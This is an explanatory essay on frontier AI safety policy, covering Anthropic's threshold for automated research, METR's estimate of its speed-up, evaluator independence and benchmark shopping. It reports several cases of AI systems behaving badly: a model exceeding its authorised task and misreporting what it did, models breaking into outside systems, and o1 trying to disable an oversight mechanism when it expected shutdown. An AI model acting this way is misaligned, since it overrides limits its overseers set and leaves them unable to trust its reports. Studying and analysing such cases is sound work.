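### Measuring a doubling at Anthropic

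The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, includes a very close decision about Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The threshold addresses the risk that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that other dangers, such as new weapons, arrive before anyone has prepared.

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress.

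Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic measures the actual rate with its own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores.

Several estimates appeared within a few months. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the figures from two earlier system cards. Zinner compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate from November.

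| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 times |
| METR's November assessment | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when more of Anthropic's recent internal models were included, so the result depends partly on the choice of models. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. With these results, a company would conclude that it had crossed the threshold if its rule is to assume so unless it can rule that out, but not if its rule is to wait until its best estimate reaches the cut-off.

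The definition of the threshold mattered even more than the measurement. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers thought could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. Staff using its most capable internal model later told METR that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These were informal self-reports, but even if staff overstated the figure sixfold, their productivity would still have doubled, which would meet the threshold under the productivity reading.

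In July Anthropic ruled out another reading, under which the threshold could be met if AI tools kept overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". Both clarifications are reasonable, but each time Anthropic chose the reading that was harder to meet, while its models were getting close to the threshold.

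In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold but called this judgement "uncertain". Zinner points out that this doesn't contradict what Anthropic told investors the next day, since the card is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic's warnings to investors became stronger. On 26 October it wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Some of the forecasts behind the decision are confidential, so outsiders can't check what Anthropic expects or why.

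The declaration is still good evidence that companies do not always find that their models fall just short. It made outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted risk report on models past the threshold. It also triggered Anthropic's plans to log all critical AI development work and to attempt unusually ambitious security research.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

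However, declaring a threshold crossed now has milder consequences for Anthropic than it once did, which makes it easier for the company to be candid. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its first policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Under those rules, crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards meant stopping. Since February 2026 it has mainly meant more reporting and safety work, apart from the commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a legal reason to disclose risks, and investors may have liked hearing that its research was speeding up.

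### Which way the rules have moved

The table below lists changes to developers' rules and to how developers applied them. Most entries come from Anthropic's changelog and Gallagher's article. "Looser" means that the change made it easier to train or release a model, or reduced the required testing or protection, whatever the reason.

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
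| Sept 2023 | Anthropic | First framework, with a promise to pause if safeguards are not ready | Stricter | To keep catastrophic risk acceptable |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Maximum interval between tests rises from three months to six | Looser | Frequent deadlines led to worse tests |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | General requirements replace fixed testing methods and the sixfold margin | Looser | Methods go out of date, and the margin is hard to measure |
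| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided triggers more testing, not automatic safeguards | Looser | The ability does not justify stronger safeguards at that level |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Stricter | Progress could outpace the ability to assess risks |
| Feb–Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds, then mostly removes, a condition tying its protocols to those of others | Unclear | Security works fully only if the whole industry adopts it |
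| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for helping moderately funded state weapons programmes | Stricter | To clarify which abilities need more than existing safeguards |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Looser | Allowed only if it would not meaningfully raise risk |
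| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by users is likelier |
| Aug 2025 | xAI | First full framework, with a 50% cut-off on MASK | Stricter | A promise made at the 2024 Seoul summit |
| Aug 2025 | xAI | Does not apply the cut-off to a coding model | Looser | The model was designed for coding |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Limits a misalignment requirement to models that also have long-range autonomy | Looser | The wording was ambiguous |
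| Feb 2026 | Google | Relies on an earlier model's published tests for Deep Think | Unclear | The underlying model was the same |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces its promise to pause with company plans and industry recommendations | Looser | If careful companies pause alone, careless ones set the pace |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Adds regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | Stricter | Transparency and accountability |
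| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Defines doubling as AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Unclear | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revises its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | To match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Steady or slowing overall progress cannot meet the doubling test | Looser | Such a trend may not accelerate |
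| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Temporarily stops training its top models on tasks that use external tools | Stricter | Its models had broken into outside systems |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Bars new frontier models from working on their successors for 14 days, except on safety | Stricter | People need time to study a model first |

Ten of these 21 changes loosen the rules, seven tighten them and four are unclear. The count isn't a fair measure of the industry, because 14 of the changes are from Anthropic, which keeps a dated log with reasons. A company without such a log may have changed its rules more often but drawn less attention. The table also leaves out Google DeepMind's 2026 update, which raised one of its security standards.

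In the table, the stricter changes add something new, such as a threshold, a report or a waiting period, while the looser ones relax an existing requirement. A new threshold barely constrains a company while its models are far below it, and the pressure to relax it grows as they approach it. But companies also discover that a rule is unworkable only when they have to follow it, so a late change doesn't prove bad faith. Whether the company replaces the rule with something equally demanding is better evidence. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with more disclosure, which helps outsiders judge the risk but doesn't oblige the company to stop.

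Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, notes that earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

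The law doesn't stop a company from loosening its voluntary safety policy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a document to comply with it that was separate from its voluntary policy and much less detailed. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against it would probably find that the company had complied, but would learn little about whether it had kept the promises in its voluntary policy.

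### Caution without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4. These include filters that block dangerous requests, continual searches for ways around those filters, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, though it hadn't established that Opus 4 needed the safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID.

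Anthropic's rules encouraged this caution. Since October 2024, they had required the company to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold, so uncertainty favoured stronger safeguards. A rule that required proof that a model was dangerous would have allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 with weaker ones.

But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed ASL-3's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It had also abandoned its 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, including the warning signs to test for, before reaching ASL-3. When Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic was therefore strict in deciding whether the safeguards applied, but it had relaxed what they had to include. The filters still made it harder for ordinary users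 to get help with weapons, which was the danger that had prompted the decision.

Anthropic took a similar approach in 2026. According to a report on the investment platform Webull, by August Anthropic was treating its models as though they had crossed the lower biological and chemical threshold. It also rated the risk more cautiously than "very low", although it thought its existing arguments would probably still support a "very low" rating.

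In September 2026, OpenAI went further and cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, shortly before its annual developer conference, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that safety always involves "a trade-off".

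The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reported that OpenAI's Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. If OpenAI always refused to release a model less safe than the last, its standard could never fall. But the public doesn't know which evaluations these were or how much worse Astra did, so it can't tell whether OpenAI will hold the next model to the same standard.

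Concern about the public's reaction may have contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release the model. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and another had accessed an Australian health database. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also just backed calls for slower AI development. Releasing a model that tended to exceed its instructions would have been embarrassing even if nothing went wrong, and far worse if something did. A developer under less scrutiny might have released it.

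### Same outline, different strictness

Developers' frameworks have become more alike in structure. When METR first compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed ones. By the March 2025 edition there were twelve, including those of Meta, Naver, G42 and Cohere. The frameworks describe how each company will test for severe risks, protect its model weights, limit misuse and hold itself accountable.

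Developers still use different terms for capability thresholds. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) compares Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds", Google's "Critical Capability Levels" and OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" capabilities, and finds that the three policies have similar "bones". A government summit in Seoul in 2024 encouraged this shared structure by getting sixteen companies to promise frameworks. Four more joined later, but six of the twenty, including Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu, had not published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice have since given developers another reason to adopt the same structure.

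Strictness has not converged in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%. That is three times the median, which implies a median of about 18%. The scores depend on the raters' own criteria and assess documents rather than conduct. Even so, a gap that large suggests that companies have not been matching the strictest published standard.

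Gallagher predicts that developers who write their own rules will "converge on the weakest rules". This has partly happened with promises to pause, which several leading developers have weakened or dropped. But OpenAI and Anthropic have become more cautious about biological weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in biological and chemical risk, and Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed its lower threshold.

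Companies' capability thresholds are hardest to compare for AI research. In 2026 OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be below its High threshold for self-improvement, while Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for automated research. The two companies define and measure these thresholds differently, so outsiders can't tell from the two statements whether Anthropic's research was further ahead or its threshold was easier to meet.

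## What evaluators depend on developers for

An evaluator with inside access to both OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to tell whose research was speeding up faster, but it would need permission from both companies, and would need it again for every later model. Developers also give evaluators free computing, decide what they may examine, control what they may publish, and recruit from the same small group of specialists as they do. Any of these could lead an evaluator to soften a finding without the developer asking. There is plenty of evidence that evaluators depend on developers, but the claim that they soften findings as a result is mostly inferred from their incentives.

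### Access to the next model

Suppose a developer decides after each evaluation whether to invite the evaluator back, with a 90% chance of an invitation each time. The evaluator can then expect to test nine more models. If blunt criticism would cut the chance to 60% each time, it can expect to test only 1.5. Even an evaluator that cares only about safety might tone down its reports, because it expects nine polite reports to do more good than one or two harsh ones.

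Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. Neither account gives an example of METR changing a finding because of this dependence.

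Dropping an evaluator also has drawbacks for the developer. Reporters would notice if METR suddenly stopped reviewing Anthropic, and few other organisations could take over the work. A little-known evaluator has much less protection against being dropped.

### Who pays

METR is funded by donations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, and accepts no payment for assessing risk. Developers do give it free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using a model. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer therefore has no fee to withhold, but it could withdraw the free tokens that support METR's other work.

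Apollo Research began on philanthropic grants, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls such support unpredictable and too small to sustain the field. An evaluator that loses a large donor may have no source of funding except the companies it tests.

Commercial evaluators such as Gray Swan sell testing to developers, so they could lose income as well as access over an unwelcome finding. Losing income puts more direct pressure on an evaluator than losing free tokens, though a firm with many customers depends less on any one of them.

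British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so no developer can cut its budget, but it still needs companies to give it access to their models. In its 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, the institute said it would publish only selected results, leave out proprietary and national security information, and not declare any system safe. The public may therefore learn less from a well-funded government evaluator than from a small non-profit.

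### Control of the scope and the text

Anthropic narrowed METR's work in the autumn of 2026. The two had planned for METR to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. There may have been a good reason, but a company that expected an embarrassing answer could do the same. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know what it didn't check.

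The developer's control over the published text has varied a lot, even for the same evaluator. The table compares METR's terms for six pieces of work. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from its evaluation of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* is the source for the embedded team's terms.

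| METR's work | What the developer could do | What METR left out as a result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Approve the post | Details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report; no effect on conclusions |
| Four-company report, early 2026 | Approve the use of its unpublished facts | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it |
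| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the post | Readers cannot tell |
| Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Team embedded at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Redact only customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture | No results yet |

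The strictest terms in the table, a full veto in the October review, led to no redactions, while the November terms led to many. This is probably because METR read a single report in October but saw raw internal data in November that would be valuable to competitors. As evaluators get deeper access, more of their evidence will be commercially sensitive, and the right to publish it will matter more.

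Most evaluators have worse terms than METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

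### Former and future colleagues

While METR was working at Anthropic, one member of its team was discussing a job there. That person declined Anthropic's offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. METR has since changed its policy so that someone in this position must step aside, according to Mother Jones. METR said that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time, but in May it acknowledged that some have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies.

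Developers pay very well, so evaluators may hope to work for one eventually. That hope can influence them even if they never take such a job, because it gives them a reason not to embarrass a potential employer.

People also move between developers, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was head of safety at the US government's testing institute from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that governs safety across OpenAI (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

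Anthropic also has ties to evaluators. Holden Karnofsky and three others wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed. In 2022, when Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center.

None of this is evidence of favouritism. People in a field of only a few hundred will mostly know each other, and Christiano's seat on the board hasn't stopped him from warning publicly that a swarm of AI agents might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Friendship is more likely to affect small choices, such as whether to call a weakness "notable" or "serious", and a recusal rule can't do much about those.

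### Shared terms and safe harbours

When evaluators negotiate separately, a developer can refuse one that asks for too much and invite another. The AI Evaluator Forum tried to address this with AEF-1, a statement of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. A shared minimum helps because an evaluator can refuse bad terms without expecting another evaluator to accept them.

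But developers don't have to accept a standard that evaluators wrote, and the forum's members still depend on them for access. Even METR, a founding member, has since given OpenAI the right to approve its GPT-5.6 post and Anthropic a veto over its October review. Anthropic's more generous terms for the embedded team followed a September essay in which Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies, so the improvement came from the developer, which can also reverse it.

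Some researchers avoid negotiation and test the public version of a model as ordinary customers. The company can still retaliate by suspending their accounts or threatening to sue, because terms of service often forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, which safety testers need to do.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbour is harder to provide, because a researcher trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks just like a criminal doing so. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers. The workshop described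 in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for both protections. In her keynote there, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that companies write their own tests and grade themselves.

Safe harbours would let researchers test models without an invitation from the developer, but only for black-box testing of models already on sale. They wouldn't help anyone test a model before its release, or find out how a company uses the models it keeps for itself.

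### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how a confidentiality clause can hide a financial interest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published this mathematics benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The benchmark consisted of new, extremely hard problems written by dozens of mathematicians, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

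On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support. Most people didn't learn that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until January 2025, after an anonymous poster complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying for their work.

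Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, then explained that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch had been wrong to accept this restriction and should have negotiated harder. He also disclosed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

Epoch later explained more fully that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch would hold back the solutions to 50 so that it could check whether a model did suspiciously well on the rest. This check catches gross cheating much more easily than subtle cheating. If a model solves 25% of the other 250 problems but only 10% of the 50, luck is an unlikely explanation. If it solves 20% of the 50, that is ten problems instead of the expected twelve or thirteen, a gap that luck could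 easily explain.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The score looked bad next to OpenAI's December result, but the two aren't directly comparable. In December OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with much more computing power per problem, and a different set of problems. There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

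The score may well have been genuine, but for several weeks people judged an impressive result without knowing that the company announcing it had paid for the test and could see the answers. Epoch's later disclosures and the held-back solutions dealt with much of that problem, but only after the launch, when the result had already had most of its effect.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had publicly criticised Anthropic before getting its best access. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and some non-public material, and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR later updated its review, published both versions and explained the differences.

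Anthropic's next *Risk Report* came out in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all from METR, considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

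Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

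Agreement that the risk is low is much less reassuring here than it would normally be. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, the next model may not be safe, and METR was about to report that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before.

Anthropic could have stopped publication but didn't. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism, but weaker evidence that a veto is harmless, because the public sees only the reviews that developers allow, and a developer with more to hide would have more reason to use the veto.

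The November assessment was much more thorough. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at around twice the earlier rate.

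The main estimate was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny says METR considered two explanations for the lower figure, either that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to do well on benchmarks than other companies'. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was.

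METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. The public report stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company was, and nobody could have discovered that without reading the private version.

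METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from automated research were low for the models it had in mid-July, but disagreed about whether those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra going further and saying that they appeared to have crossed it already. Five days after METR's criticism, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The criticism may have contributed to that statement, although Anthropic gave other reasons.

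Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The details of bottlenecks are especially important because people who doubt that AI research will keep accelerating mostly expect some bottleneck to slow it down. METR was allowed to describe in general terms what was missing, and wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

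Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a serious reason, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, so an outsider can't tell how much each influenced the redactions. Later in November, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found a much smaller acceleration. Perhaps OpenAI had less to protect, but its report suggests that developers can disclose more than Anthropic did.

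*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) set a standard that the November report couldn't meet. Cotra accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on the hard questions. Otherwise a company could get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She also says that developers learn about one another mainly from public documents, because sharing details in private is socially and legally difficult. If so, rivals will form their expectations about Anthropic from METR's headline figure, without the evidence needed to judge it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default.

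Having to show records to an outside evaluator can make a developer check them more carefully, even before the evaluator writes anything and whatever the contract says about publication. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some that its search for escaped tests had missed. They included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. The new search found no further incidents as serious as those four.

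METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator with no legal powers can publicly disagree with a developer, correct a misleading impression and bring new facts to light. But Anthropic had invited METR in, so this record is little evidence of what an evaluator could do at a developer that would rather not know what it finds. Anthropic compares its new arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners home if it dislikes their findings, or cancel one of their checks halfway through. The European Commission's powers are closer to those of bank examiners. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the draft rules on the Commission's powers partly because spelling out the right to see model weights would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access.

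### Rewards for alarming results

Evaluators also have reasons to exaggerate. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that the media and the public reward evaluators for frightening discoveries about what a model can do. How often the model would do it matters more for safety but is much less newsworthy. A model that deceives its users 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does so 50% of the time.

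Developers can also benefit from evidence that a model can scheme or hack, because it suggests that the model is very capable and so helps them convince investors that they are close to human-level AI. Leicht thinks developers encourage such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards. METR's November report is open to this suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR announced that the company's models were improving twice as fast as before. But the work had begun earlier in the year, and METR also reported that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training without people.

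The two pressures don't cancel out. An evaluator will please reporters, donors and the developer if it finds a model astonishingly powerful but safe enough to release. It will disappoint reporters if it finds the model unremarkable, and upset the developer if it finds the model's safeguards inadequate. METR's October review found inadequate safeguards, which is a reason to take it seriously.

Leicht also points out that people can read the same result in opposite ways. In December 2024, for example, Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests in which Apollo had strongly urged it to pursue a goal and led it to believe that it would be shut down. A worried reader could conclude that the model had tried to escape control, and a sceptic that it had done roughly what the testers pushed it to do, but a regulator could not determine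 from either reading where to set a limit.

OpenAI released o1 anyway. Leicht complains that when ordinary releases follow alarming results, everyone learns to ignore the results. He argues that if the models really are dangerous, evaluators should demand that companies stop. If the results are only a warning about later models, evaluators should make that clear, or people will accuse them of raising false alarms. He proposes that each evaluation lead to a recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", though it need not come from the evaluator. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad test result can now stop a release, but in that case the recommendation came from inside the company.

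Leicht also objects to evaluators' ties to advocacy. The donors who support evaluators often support groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations, so the lobbying can look like an attempt to create business for their friends. In 2024 Dan Hendrycks was involved with Gray Swan while helping to shape SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to hire outside auditors. He later gave up his stake, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some political support over the episode. Leicht wants evaluators to become ordinary businesses that promote no cause, with governments and civil society deciding what they should test. That would remove one conflict of interest but make evaluators more dependent on paying customers.

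Officials in the Trump administration have distrusted evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to work out how they can do the most good. Many of its members and donors consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent problems. The ties are real, and someone who expects a catastrophe may be too quick to see signs of one. But people who think a danger is imaginary rarely spend their careers measuring it, so a government that excluded everyone with such ties would have few experienced evaluators left. It could instead check their work, if it had access to the evidence. If a government neither trusts private evaluators nor pays for enough testing of its own, those evaluators have to rely on AI companies and on donors who are worried about AI.

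## What happens when a company chooses and pays its auditor

Under the auditee-pays model, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Most financial audits and credit ratings work this way, and economists have measured the effects in several industries. AI auditing has a much shorter record, but some evaluators already charge developers, and the largest American developers have agreed to audits by outside firms.

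If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor might soften a report to keep a client. A developer could also get a misleading result from honest auditors by choosing which of their results to publish.

### Publishing the best result

Suppose a developer's model is slightly too dangerous to pass a safety test. The test's scores vary from one run to the next, and the model's true score is one standard deviation (the typical size of the test's error) below the pass mark. The model would pass a single test 16% of the time. If the developer commissions several independent tests and publishes only the best result, the chance of a published pass rises quickly with the number of tests.

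| Tests commissioned | Chance of a pass if the developer publishes the best result | Chance of a pass if it must publish the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | Under 0.1% |

Although every test in the table is honest and unbiased, the best of five results overstates the model's safety by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and a reader who sees only that result can't tell. A developer could keep hiring evaluators until one passes the model without intending to deceive anyone, if it sincerely believes that the earlier ones made mistakes. This would take about six attempts on average. At Brundage and colleagues' prices for a basic audit, five attempts would cost only $1.5 million to $3 million.

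Evaluator shopping means choosing among evaluators, or among their results, to get the most favourable one. It works best when tests are imprecise. If the test's error were half as large, the same model would be two standard deviations below the pass mark, and at least one of five tests would pass it only 11% of the time. Shopping also works less well when evaluators all use the same methods, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

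The clearest example in AI comes from a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Developers could see how each version scored and publish only the best score.

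How much this helps is disputed. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) later estimated a gain of 32 to 56 points from 27 versions, using a sample of Arena matches. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 50-point advantage wins 57% of the time instead of half, and one with an 11-point advantage wins 52% of the time.

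Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer that can publish the higher score benefits from such chance differences. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs developers to keep submitting models.

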